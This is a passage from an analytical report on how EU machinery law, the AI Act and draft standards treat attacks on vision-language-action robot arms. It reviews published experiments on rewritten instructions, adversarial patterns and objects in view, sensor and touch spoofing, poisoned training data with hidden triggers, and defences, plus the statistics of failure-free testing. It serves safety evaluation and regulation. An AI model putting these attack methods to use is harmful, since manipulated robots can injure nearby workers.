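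Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, requires that connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, does not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for compliance and protect them adequately against "accidental or intentional corruption". The machine must be able to show which safety-relevant software is installed on it and must collect evidence when someone changes that software or its configuration.

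The weights of the VLA model are data, and an intruder who replaced them could change every movement of the arm. The risk assessment again determines whether they are critical for compliance. A manufacturer has to protect the weights if it relies on the model to keep blades away from people. It can classify them as non-critical if it relies only on the safety controller, but it must still prevent a connected device from causing a hazardous situation.

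It is less clear whether corruption includes a printed pattern that someone leaves on the packing bench to mislead the model, because Annex III does not define the word. The pattern could count as corruption because the arm's movement depends on data from the camera, and someone has deliberately made that data misleading. It could also fall outside the term, since the camera has worked properly and recorded the bench accurately. Nobody has connected a device or altered any software, so the machine would have no intervention to log.

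The narrower reading of section 1.1.9 is more convincing because the section's provisions all concern connections, components, software or data. Elsewhere, the annex uses different wording for interference through sensors, in a rule that applies only when a machine runs with a guard removed. In that mode, the machine's mode selector must prevent anyone from setting off hazardous functions by acting on the sensors.

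On the narrower reading of "corruption", the provisions that apply to the same dangerous movement can depend on how an intruder causes it. If the intruder alters the image on its way from the camera to the computer, sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 both apply. If the intruder instead puts a printed pattern in front of the lens, only section 1.2.1 clearly applies, because the pattern is an external influence even if it corrupts nothing. The legal duty therefore doesn't depend on the meaning of "corruption", although the main standard on the subject largely depends on it.

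### The draft standard on corruption

That standard is EN 50742, which CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards organisation, is preparing at the Commission's request. According to CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the standard is meant to cover the requirements in section 1.1.9 and two parts of section 1.2.1, including the one about malicious attempts. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reports that the final draft was in its formal vote on 5 October 2026.

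A manufacturer can follow the draft in two ways. One uses IEC 62443, an existing series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. The other starts from the machine's own risk assessment:

1. The manufacturer identifies the software, communications and interfaces that an attacker could use to affect safety.
2. It estimates the attack potential from how exposed the machine is, how capable an attacker might be and how much time the attacker would have.
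3. It gives each safety-related function a security level, from SRSL0 for completely isolated networks to SRSL3 where an attack is highly probable.
4. It chooses protective measures to match the level.

Typical measures include closing unused ports, requiring authentication before anyone changes a speed limit, and starting only software that carries the manufacturer's digital signature. If the safety controller detects altered data, the machine must go into a safe state. The security levels resemble the performance levels for safety functions, but they describe how much protection a function needs, not what share of attacks the machine must survive.

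CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the draft circulated for comment, rests on the premise that "Vulnerabilities cannot create new hazards". Its reasoning is that nobody can predict whether someone will exploit a weakness, so a manufacturer can only assess how the exploit would affect functional safety. This is sensible for a metal press, where an attacker might disable the guard but the risk assessment already includes a crushed hand.

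The premise is more doubtful for the packing arm. A programmed machine has a short list of movements, and the manufacturer can examine each one. An attacker who can influence a VLA model can choose from everything the arm can physically do with the objects in reach, such as balancing a hot package on the edge of the bench. A threat analysis that starts from the listed hazards will not find a hazard that the manufacturer left off the list. A defender of the draft would answer that this hazard existed all along and the manufacturer overlooked it, which may be correct by definition but does not help the analysis find it.

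The draft's scope leaves two further gaps for learned models. It includes software and data that could influence safety, and IBF Solutions lists networks, USB ports, memory cards, remote access and cloud connections as examples of the interfaces the draft covers. These all give access to the machine's electronics, but a picture on the bench can affect the model without using any of them. The scope also excludes external systems and services, though it includes the interface to them. If the VLA model runs on its supplier's server, the draft covers the arm's connection to that server but not the protection of the weights stored there.

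The draft contains long worked examples and devotes 37 of its 67 pages to threat modelling for safety systems. The examples include a packaging machine and a radio-controlled loading crane, and IBF Solutions reports that the committee is developing more for later editions. An example with a learned action policy would be a natural addition because the committee would have to decide how to treat manipulated scenes.

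The mismatch between the draft and the law could mislead manufacturers. Once the Commission cites EN 50742, a company that has closed its ports and signed its software might claim a presumption of conformity with the whole rule on malicious attempts, even if nobody has tested the robot with a misleading object in front of its camera. An authority could answer that the presumption covers only what the standard covers. The Commission could settle this in advance by attaching a restriction to the citation.

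### Cybersecurity in ISO 10218 and the Cyber Resilience Act

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 contained nothing about cybersecurity. Hartmann and colleagues report that Clause 5.1.16 of the new Part 1 requires a cyber threat assessment. If the assessment finds that a threat could lead to a safety risk, and only then, the manufacturer must secure the communication interfaces, authenticate users and use encrypted protocols.

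The clause sensibly ties security to injury, but it doesn't require anyone to test the robot by attacking it. All the measures it triggers control who can communicate with the robot. An authorised worker can still read out a manipulated instruction from a delivery note, and encryption won't stop it from reaching the model. The robot maker may also finish its threat assessment before the integrator adds the camera and the VLA model.

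The standard also requires software that sets the limits of a safety function to generate a checksum, a short number that is calculated from the settings and changes if someone alters them. Safety messages need protection against corruption, delay and masking, in which a false message passes for a genuine one. The user instructions must describe the functions that prevent unauthorised access and the organisational measures the user must take.

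A manufacturer could also calculate a checksum for the action policy's weights. This would reveal if someone replaced the model after delivery. It would not reveal poisoned training data, because the manufacturer would calculate the checksum from weights that already contained the poisoned behaviour. A digital signature would not reveal poisoned data either, since it only verifies who released the model.

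The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on products with digital elements, covers more than physical safety. Manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect programs and data against unauthorised changes, test the product's security regularly and supply security updates. The main duties don't apply yet. They will overlap with section 1.1.9 of the Machinery Regulation, but a recital of that regulation expressly allows for other cybersecurity laws.

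The duty on known vulnerabilities could be hard to meet for learned models. If a VLA model's tendency to misread a certain printed pattern is an exploitable vulnerability, a manufacturer that knows about the pattern is not allowed to sell the robot until it has dealt with the weakness. Manufacturers will probably resist that reading, because researchers have published attacks on many VLA models and a patch for one pattern may not stop the next. Their objection would be reasonable, since the duty suits programming flaws that an update can remove. Supporters of the strict reading can reply that a security law should cover a weakness that lets an outsider move a robot arm.

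Standards for the Act are not complete either. CYS, Cyprus's standards body, lists formal votes dated 9 October 2026 on a vocabulary and on a standard for general principles, risk management and activities over a product's life. Both cover products with digital elements in general, so they are unlikely to explain how to test a robot against attacks on its camera images.

### Data poisoning and adversarial examples in the AI Act

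The AI Act deals with attacks on learned models by name. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law, Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised people who try to change their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. The protective measures must, "where appropriate", address these attacks among others:

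- data poisoning, which manipulates the data used to train the model;
- model poisoning, which manipulates ready-made components used in training;
- adversarial examples, which are "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

The printed pattern on the packing bench fits the description of an adversarial example well. The Act defines input data as data that the system is given or acquires directly, and a camera image is acquired directly. Nobody has to break into the computer to supply one, so the argument over "corruption" hardly arises under Article 15.

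Article 9 also requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, to test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before it goes on the market. The tests must ensure that the system complies with all the technical requirements for high-risk AI, including Article 15. Together, the two articles are the closest thing in EU law to a compulsory test against manipulated inputs. A provider could still argue that other evidence of its defences is enough, because Article 15 requires measures but doesn't prescribe an attack test.

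The provider also sets the threshold. One company could require that its robot bring a blade too close to a person in fewer than one in 10,000 manipulated trials, while another allows one in 100, and both would have defined a threshold in advance. The law requires the threshold to be appropriate to the system's purpose and the remaining risk to be acceptable, but it gives no figure for either. Under Article 15, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, not prescribe them.

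The Act requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, along with known circumstances that could reduce them. A warehouse operator could see from these whether a robot maker had tested manipulated images at all. The Act also lets providers achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe arrangements, so a robot maker could rely partly on a separate safety controller instead of making the model more resistant.

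Since the change of July 2026, these articles no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Union requires the Commission to add a version of them to Annex III, but that version will not cover the packing arm's action policy. Based on discussions with industry, the UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade says in its *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) that relatively few machines currently seem likely to meet the high-risk conditions. The memorandum covers the change because EU machinery law applies in Northern Ireland.

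According to the memorandum, the Commission may also leave out AI Act requirements where the Machinery Regulation already deals with the same risk, for example for control functions. That could weaken the rules on attacks. The Commission might decide that the Machinery Regulation's wording on malicious attempts already covers Article 15 of the AI Act, and omit that article's list of named attacks. Manufacturers would then lose the only clear instruction to consider poisoned training data and misleading inputs. The Commission would also have to explain how the shorter version gives a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, as the July regulation requires.

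### Standards for AI and for AI in safety functions

Harmonised standards are supposed to provide most of the technical detail for Articles 9 and 15. The Commission requested them in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the European standards organisations missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. By that update, the organisations had published one harmonised standard and were still developing the rest. Manufacturers therefore have no harmonised standard for the AI Act's requirements on risk management, robustness or cybersecurity.

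The published standard is EN 18286:2026, on quality management for companies that provide AI systems. IBF Solutions reports that the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. A quality management system governs how a company works, for example who approves a model for release and how staff handle complaints. It can make a company carry out and record its planned tests, but it doesn't determine whether a test plan that omits manipulated images is good enough.

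ISO/TR 22100-5, a technical report from 2021, discusses how machine learning affects risk assessment under the machinery standard ISO 12100. According to IBF Solutions, the draft revision of ISO 12100 includes the report's contents and covers unintended, self-developing behaviour of AI. A negative ISO vote at the end of 2025 delayed that revision, so the 2010 edition remains the reference for risk assessments.

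ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 deals with AI and functional safety, the discipline behind performance levels and PFHD. IBF Solutions describes it as the first basis for developing and controlling safety functions that use AI. It covers AI inside a safety function, such as a learned person detector that triggers a stop, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It also covers conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, as with the packing arm. It discusses resistance to malicious inputs, among other properties.

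TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers information but no requirements. A manufacturer can use it to structure an argument but cannot pass or fail it. The follow-up ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is intended to provide requirements for AI in functional safety. Those requirements would help an assessor examine a learned person detector, but they would help less with an action policy unless the manufacturer gave it a safety function.

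The table sets out what each rule or document covers. The rows on the AI Act concern high-risk systems only.

| Requirement | Object tested or examined | Are attacks considered? | Is there a numerical threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III, general principles | The whole machine, through a risk assessment | Not expressly | No |
| Annex III, 1.1.9 | Connections, and critical hardware, software and data | Yes, intentional corruption | No |
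| Annex III, 1.2.1 | The control system | Yes, reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts | No |
| EN 50742 (final draft) | Interfaces, software and data that affect safety | Yes, mainly through electronic access | Four security levels, but no limit on successful attacks |
| ISO 10218-1:2025, 5.1.16 | The robot before integration | Yes, in a cyber threat assessment | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The product's digital elements and the handling of vulnerabilities | Yes | No |
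| AI Act, Article 9 | The high-risk AI system | Indirectly, because tests must ensure compliance with Article 15 | The provider sets its own in advance |
| AI Act, Article 15 | The high-risk AI system | Yes, including data poisoning and adversarial examples | No, only an "appropriate level" |
| EN 18286:2026 | The provider's quality management system | It sets no attack test for the model | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | AI used in or alongside safety functions | Yes, as a risk factor | No, it is guidance only |

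## What attacks on robot actions have achieved in experiments

Researchers have repeatedly caused robots that run on learned models to fail at their tasks, both in simulators and on real arms. There is much less evidence that an attacker could make such a robot injure someone, because most studies count failed tasks and do not measure how close the arm came to a person.

Reported failure rates also need a baseline, since the models often fail without being attacked. Many of the studies use OpenVLA, an open-source VLA model with seven billion weights, and LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks divided into four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). OpenVLA fails about 23.5 per cent of the time without an attack. If an attack raises the failure rate to 40 per cent, it accounts for only about 16.5 percentage points of that rate.

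The attacker's knowledge of the model makes a large difference too. An attacker with full access has the weights and can calculate which changes to an input will affect the movement most. Without that access, the attacker has to try inputs and observe the outputs, or prepare the attack on another model and hope that it also works on the robot's model. If a manufacturer adapts a freely downloadable model for its robot, attackers may have partial knowledge of it because they can study the original.

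### Instructions

*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who can change only the instruction's text, once, before the robot starts. The altered text still had to read like the original command and could not mention the attacker's goal. An attack counted as successful only if the robot failed its original task and reached the end state the attacker had chosen, such as leaving a bowl on a plate instead of on the stove. In experiments in simulation and on hardware, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against seven of nine vision-language-action architectures.

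This definition of success is strict. A robot that drops the bowl or stops halfway has not reached the attacker's end state, so ordinary failures do not inflate the result. However, the attacker had to test candidate texts on the same model beforehand. A misplaced bowl injures nobody, but an attacker with the same control over the packing arm could choose whether it carries a towel or a knife past the worker.

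Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Fails*, used a weaker definition of a successful attack. Their test suite, VLA-Fool, counts every failed task as one. They ran it on a version of OpenVLA adapted to LIBERO, in simulation only, with five trials per task. Attacks on the instruction alone produced average failure rates from 40 to 82 per cent, and the most effective one needed no access to the model's weights. Attacks that manipulated the match between image and instruction produced averages between 96 and 100 per cent.

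The high failure rates are convincing, but the low ones are weak evidence that the attacks worked. Yan and colleagues do not report how often their model fails when undisturbed. If it fails about as often as OpenVLA does in other studies, the mildest attacks on its instructions added only about 16 percentage points to the failure rate. They also summarise the failure rates as above 60 per cent across all categories of variation, but several averages in their table are between 40 and 56 per cent.

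Safeguards that check the language of commands can also approve a series of commands that together have a harmful physical result. Puthumanaillam and colleagues found that superficially cleaning up the text was not enough to defend against altered instructions, and that a robust defence had to return the whole command to a standard form. This defence would suit the packing arm better than a household robot, because commands to the arm mostly name items from a known list of goods.

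### Objects in view

Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) presented *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, an early systematic study of misleading patterns in the camera's view, at the computer vision conference ICCV. They tested OpenVLA on LIBERO with 50 runs of each task, or 500 per suite, and counted a run as failed if the robot had not finished within a time limit. The average failure rate was 23.5 per cent with no pattern in view and 28.3 per cent with a random pattern. The rate reached 100 per cent with patterns prepared using full access to a model.

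The attacks also carried over between versions of the model. Patterns that Wang and colleagues prepared on the general version of OpenVLA caused average failure rates between 51 and 100 per cent in versions adapted to LIBERO, depending on the attacker's goal. Failure rates can understate how much control an attacker has over the arm. When an attack targeted a rotation that mattered little to the tasks, it changed the movement considerably, but the robot often still finished the task.

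*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) adds a control to the same benchmark: a harmless picture in the camera's view, which raised OpenVLA's failure rate from 23.5 to 39.5 per cent. The attacks raised it to 100 per cent with full access and to between 79 and 86 per cent without it. Roughly 40 to 47 points of the lower range therefore come from the attack itself, and the rest from ordinary failures and visual clutter. Other groups have also driven OpenVLA to near-total failure in LIBERO, so it is hard to doubt that these attacks work there, but the evidence covers one model family in one simulator.

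Newer models resist these attacks better, at least in simulation. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, compared models under the same type of attack, usually with 500 runs per suite and condition:

| Model and suite | Tasks completed, undisturbed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Goal | 79.2% | 0% |
| OpenVLA, Long | 53.8% | 0% |
| π0, Goal | 93.8% | 49.6% |
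| π0, Long | 81.0% | 32.8% |

π0 is a VLA model from the American company Physical Intelligence. It still lost about half of its successes, so it is more robust than OpenVLA without being robust enough to rely on.

A second camera helps only if the attacker cannot affect both. Zhang and colleagues tested this with OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA that uses a main camera and one on the wrist. It completed 93.2 per cent of the Long tasks without an attack, 68.4 per cent when the attack affected only the main camera, 48.2 per cent when it affected only the wrist camera and 10.0 per cent when it affected both. A manufacturer that tested its cameras one at a time would therefore greatly underestimate the attack's effect.

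In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who could see a model's outputs but not its weights. The attack placed a small object in the workspace of a two-armed robot, and was tested on 13 tasks with ten random seeds each. In a tidy workspace, it reduced π0's success rate from 75 to 36 per cent, and that of RDT, a model with 1.2 billion weights, from 57 to 26 per cent. In cluttered scenes with changing light, both models failed about two-thirds of the tasks even without the object. With it, their success rates fell to about 2 per cent, which is the result Yang and colleagues emphasise.

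The object's effect also depended on how many cameras could see it. It lowered the models' performance by 31 to 40 points when all three cameras could see it, but by only 14 to 19 points when one could. If the packing arm's maker can arrange its cameras so that few places on the bench are visible to all of them, an attacker will find it harder to put an object where it works well.

### Sensors

Attackers can also interfere with a robot's sensors. In *Phantom Menace*, presented at the AI conference AAAI, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who know nothing about the model and can only send physical signals at its cameras and microphones. The study covers four VLA models on LIBERO and on a real Franka arm, with six kinds of camera interference and two of microphone interference. The percentages below are the share of tasks completed, averaged over the four LIBERO suites and, under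 attack, over all six kinds of camera interference.

| Model | Simulation, undisturbed | Simulation, medium interference | Simulation, strong interference | Real arm, undisturbed | Real arm, interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 77% | 28% | 16% | 5 of 10 | 0 of 60 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 87% | 72% | 8 of 10 | 1 of 60 |
| π0 | 94% | 89% | 75% | 10 of 10 | 11 of 60 |
| π0-fast | 86% | 82% | 75% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 60 |

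The table supports Lu and colleagues' claim of strong agreement between the simulated and physical results for OpenVLA, but not for the other three models. Under the strongest interference, π0-fast (a variant of π0) completed three-quarters of its tasks in simulation but none on the real arm. A plausible reason is that the team had adapted the models to the real arm with only an hour of demonstrations. A manufacturer that had tested π0-fast only in the simulator would have considered it fairly robust.

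On the real arm, the attacks led to dropped objects, collisions, wrong grasps and erratic movement. Any of these could hurt someone nearby, but Lu and colleagues did not measure how close anyone was or report how often each failure occurred.

The microphone tests showed that some of the benchmark's tasks do not measure whether a robot follows instructions. When interference removed the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT still completed about 98 per cent of the Object tasks, because it could infer the job from the scene. In the Goal suite, where one scene allows several jobs, its success rate fell to about 10 per cent. A packing arm tested with the same goods in the same positions could likewise score well without following instructions. False instructions, which only told the robot to stand still, reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to between 0 and 7 per cent but had very little effect on π0-fast.

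Touch sensors are vulnerable too. *PhantomTac* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considered an attacker who can handle an object before the robot grips it but has no access to the robot. In tests on real robots, the attack made commercial touch sensors report false forces, so the hand crushed or dropped the object. It succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time when the grip was within 8 millimetres of the expected position. The measured harm was to objects, but a dropped kitchen knife could also injure a packer. Because the attack targets force readings, a VLA model that resists misleading images would not necessarily resist it.

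### Violations of safety limits in ANNIE

*ANNIE* comes closer to measuring danger, because it counts an attack as successful when the robot breaks one of the limits on distance, speed and contact that Huang and colleagues derived from ISO/TS 15066. Their attacker has full access to the model and can alter camera images before they reach it, either inside a camera bought from a supplier, in the robot's memory or on the connection to a cloud server. This attacker needs a way into the electronics, unlike someone who leaves an object on the bench.

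They sorted these violations into three levels of severity. A critical violation means that a robot using a dangerous tool comes too close to a person. This level follows the specification's strictest form of shared work, in which the robot stops whenever someone enters its space. A dangerous violation means that an object moves too fast or the gripper lets go at the wrong moment while people and robots share the space, for instance when the robot hands over hot tea. A risky violation means that the robot hits something it should have avoided, such as a wall or another object, but nobody is in the immediate area, so only the first two levels concern direct harm to people.

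The benchmark has nine scenarios, three for each level, in a simulator with a Franka arm and two cameras. The simulator can automatically measure values such as the distance between a knife and a person. Of the benchmark's 2,400 sequences of images and actions, Huang and colleagues used about 240 per scenario to train the attack. They tested it on 20 per scenario, so each model's average for a level rests on 60 test runs.

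The small size of the two models, ACT and Baku, also limits the conclusions. Huang and colleagues describe them as VLA models, but they have only 10 to 100 million weights, and OpenVLA is at least 70 times larger. The table gives the share of runs with a violation, averaged across scenarios.

| Level | Scenarios | Baku | ACT | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Cutting an apple with a knife, opening a can, opening a box with scissors | 83% | 60% | 72% |
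| Dangerous | Placing a cup on a plate, a fork near a plate, an apple on a plate | 60% | 43% | 52% |
| Risky | Putting a sponge in a sink, pouring wine, taking coffee | 53% | 47% | 50% |

The averages in the paper's text are different, at 52 per cent for critical violations, 67 per cent for dangerous ones and 50 per cent for risky ones. In both sets of figures, about half or more of the attacks succeeded, but the most vulnerable level differs, so a manufacturer cannot rely on either set to decide whether sharp tools or fast movements need more protection.

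The share of runs that broke the limit ranged from 10 per cent, when Baku placed a cup on a plate, to 100 per cent, when it opened a box with scissors. An average over three scenarios depends heavily on the choice of scenarios, and Huang and colleagues deliberately chose ones likely to expose hazards. Their figures are therefore better evidence that such violations can happen than of how often they would happen in a warehouse.

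The scenario results also show that task failure is a poor measure of danger. When ACT had to place a cup on a plate, the attack made every run fail but caused a safety violation in only 20 per cent of them. When Baku had to put an apple on a plate, its success rate fell by only a fifth, yet it broke a safety limit in 70 per cent of runs.

The percentages warrant caution for three reasons. Huang and colleagues give no violation rate for the undisturbed robots, so some of the violations might have occurred without an attack. The limits are also simpler than those in the robot standards. For example, *ANNIE* checks distance against a fixed threshold, unlike speed and separation monitoring. Finally, nobody measured contact force or pressure, so a violation does not predict an injury.

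The third reason is the attacker's full access to the model. Without that access, the success rate against ACT fell from 50 to 10 per cent. An attack with full access that pushed the arm in random directions also reached 10 per cent, so the lower figure may reflect little more than the effect of disturbing the robot. However, in one scenario the attack still succeeded in every run when it altered only about one image in three.

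Huang and colleagues also tested the attack on a real UR3 arm controlled by ACT. They told the robot to cut an apple, applied the attack to recorded images and then replayed the resulting movements on the arm. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm pointed the knife at a nearby person and moved towards them. This is the most direct evidence of danger to a person in any of these experiments. It shows that a real arm can carry out the movements the attack produces, but not that the attack works live, when each movement changes what the camera records next.

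### Training data

An attacker can build unsafe behaviour into a robot's policy by corrupting its training data, without going near the robot. Li and colleagues describe several such attacks in their survey of VLA safety. A model with a hidden trigger can behave normally in ordinary tests and change its behaviour only when the trigger appears. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists such triggers as a threat to a robot's perception, planning and actions.

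The success rate of these attacks is informative only alongside the model's performance without the trigger, because the better the model normally performs, the less reason anyone has to suspect it. An assessor can add manipulated images to a test of the packing arm, but would have to guess which object or phrase is the hidden trigger. The manufacturer is better placed to prevent the attack because it can control where its models and demonstrations come from.

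### Results on real robots

Hardware trials are slower and more expensive than simulation, so there are fewer of them. The table gives the results from five of the studies, which used the UR10e (Wang and colleagues), the two-armed ALOHA robot (Yang and colleagues), the PiPER arm (Zhang and colleagues), the Franka arm (Lu and colleagues) and the UR3 (Huang and colleagues).

| Robot and model | What the attacker could reach | Trials | Undisturbed | Under attack |
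|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR10e, OpenVLA | Objects in view | 100 | Not reported | Attack succeeded in over 43% |
| ALOHA, π0 | Objects in view | Five tasks, number of trials not stated | 60.2% of tasks completed | 28.4% completed |
| ALOHA, RDT | Objects in view | Five tasks, number of trials not stated | 43.2% completed | 17.6% completed |
| PiPER, π0 | Objects in view | 400 per condition | 68.0% completed | 20.3% completed |
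| Franka, four models | Cameras | 40 undisturbed, 240 attacked | 33 of 40 completed | 12 of 240 completed |
| UR3, ACT | Camera images, replayed | 10 | Not reported | Knife moved towards a person in 4 |

The PiPER result is the strongest of these because it combines many trials with a baseline without the attack. Zhang and colleagues ran 100 trials for each of four tasks, varying the object positions and camera viewpoints. The attack lowered the robot's performance by about 48 points, far more than chance could explain.

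Simulation can overstate or understate an attack's effect on a real robot. The attack by Wang and colleagues caused failure in up to 100 per cent of simulated runs but in just over 43 per cent of trials on the UR10e. For π0 and π0-fast, the camera interference was much more damaging on the real Franka arm than in simulation. Yang and colleagues found closer agreement, with the effect on the real robot about four-fifths as large as in simulation. An assessor therefore cannot apply one standard correction to simulated results and needs at least some trials on the actual robot.

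None of the five papers mentions a certified safety function being active during the attacks. Industrial arms such as the UR10e have built-in safety functions, and some may have been active, but the papers do not report whether any intervened. The results show what an attacker can make the action policy do, but not how far the packing arm would get before its scanner or speed limit stopped it.

### Defences

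Most of the defences use adversarial training, which retrains the model on manipulated examples so that it learns to act correctly despite the manipulation. Lu and colleagues added simulated camera interference to the training data of all four models. OpenVLA's average success rose from 28 to 51 per cent under medium interference, but fell by about three points without interference. Models that were already robust in simulation gained less, with π0 rising from 89 to 92 per cent. One kind of interference still prevented OpenVLA from completing any of the Long tasks.

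The retraining used the same six kinds of interference as the test, and the team evaluated it only in simulation. The results are therefore good evidence that a model can learn to cope with interference its makers already know about, but weak evidence that retraining would protect the packing arm, because its attacker can choose a different kind.

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and tries to detect the attack. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes a detector that checks whether the camera images agree with the robot's internal measurements of its position. Under three attacks using misleading patterns, OpenVLA completed between 0 and 7 per cent of tasks without the detector and between 42 and 73 per cent with it, in 100 simulated runs per suite. An attacker who knows about the detector might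 try to keep the images and measurements consistent, which would be a harder test.

Zhang and colleagues ran that kind of harder test on retrained models. On the Long tasks, retraining raised OpenVLA-OFT's success under attack from 10.0 to 85.2 per cent against attacks prepared on the original model. When the attacker prepared a new attack against the retrained model, success fell to 43.8 per cent. On the Goal tasks, a new attack reduced success less, from 96.2 to 85.4 per cent. A manufacturer that tests its defence only with old attacks may therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

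Protection against one attack may not extend to another. After retraining against one type of misleading pattern, OpenVLA completed 60.4 per cent of the Goal tasks when it faced that type but only 2.8 per cent with a different type. A broader training method raised these figures to 74.6 and 73.0 per cent. Wide protection is therefore possible, but a good result against a single attack does not demonstrate it.

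Zhang and colleagues' main contribution is a way to reuse a defence. They trained it on some tasks, then transferred it to models specialised in others without retraining those models against the attack. Under the original attack, the transferred defence raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 22.2 to 95.4 per cent on the Goal tasks and from 10.0 to 79.4 per cent on the Long tasks. A company that adapts its packing arm to new goods every few months could find this useful, because it would not have to develop the defence again each time.

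The improvement was smaller on the real PiPER arm. Under attack, π0 completed 45.8 per cent of its trials with the transferred defence and 48.5 per cent after retraining for the specific task, compared with 20.3 per cent for the original model. Even the model retrained for the task therefore failed about half of its trials under attack. The original model failed about a third of its trials when undisturbed.

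## What a passed evaluation can prove, and for how long

Suppose the packing arm's maker runs 300 trials beside a dummy, and the arm never brings a blade too close. The result supports only the claim that, under the same conditions, the arm would bring a blade too close in at most about 1 per cent of trials. It no longer supports that claim once the model changes, and it doesn't cover cases where someone searches for a picture that makes the arm go wrong.

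### The limit from failure-free trials

The classic analysis comes from two papers of 1993. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, model a program that fails with the same small probability $p$ on every input. The chance of at least one failure in $n$ inputs is $1-(1-p)^n$, so the chance of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. To get a limit with 95 per cent confidence, an assessor looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would still turn up one time in twenty:

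$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. If the true rate were higher than this, a clean record would be unlikely.

| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper end of the range for PL d, a manufacturer needs about 3 million hours without a failure. One robot running day and night would take 342 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would take 125 days.

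That is expensive but not impossible. Butler and Finelli classify a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ as "moderate reliability" and argue that testing is infeasible for rates below 10⁻⁷. If a system may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

Engineers can calculate a safety controller's PFHD without any such test, from the known failure rates of its parts. An action policy has no parts with known failure rates. Its mistakes are closer to what Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, call design faults, which are there from the start and cause a failure when a particular, non-obvious combination of events occurs. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a paper from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, reports that the general functional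 safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing of software but notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

An assessor who already has good reason to be confident in a system may need fewer trials. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a cautious form of Bayesian inference that combines prior confidence in a low failure rate with the test results. For driverless cars, this could reduce the required mileage to a feasible level. The method suits a machine that resembles decades of earlier designs. The packing arm's maker has much less basis for prior confidence, since VLA models still fail a good share of ordinary tasks even when nobody disturbs them.

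### How many trials a test really contains

Robot researchers usually work with far smaller numbers. *NoTVLA* (2025), which presents a method for adapting robot models, ran 20 trials per task on real hardware and describes them as "deployment sanity checks". *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials show a success rate of at least 83.2 per cent. This is a little lower than the table implies because it comes from a two-sided interval. A robot that injured someone in one trial out of ten could quite easily pass such a test.

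Measuring a rate takes more trials than ruling out a high one. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, estimates that measuring a rate to within ten percentage points either way takes about 100 real trials for each combination of conditions. If the packing arm's maker wanted that precision for 30 kinds of goods under three kinds of lighting, it would need 9,000 trials, or 150 hours at one minute each. Comparing two versions of a model takes even more trials. *Physical AI* calculates that a tester needs about 356 trials of each version to distinguish a success rate of 60 per cent from one of 70. Stopping a test as soon as the result is clear can save up to 32 per cent of the trials in such comparisons.

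These calculations assume independent trials. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up, an operator or a continuous run. Three hundred trials on one bench in one afternoon give an assessor little evidence about the same work under a different lamp. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that a claim about new objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of trials. If the packing arm's 300 trials used ten different knives, the limit for an eleventh knife is based on ten cases and is about 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

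The test conditions also have to resemble those of real use. Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases must statistically represent the inputs the program will meet in operation, and that nobody can predict a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. This condition is hard to meet for a product whose main attraction is that customers can give it unforeseen jobs. A manufacturer can meet it by narrowing the claim, for example to listed goods on a standard bench, and stating those limits in the instructions.

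### Random trials and a deliberate attacker

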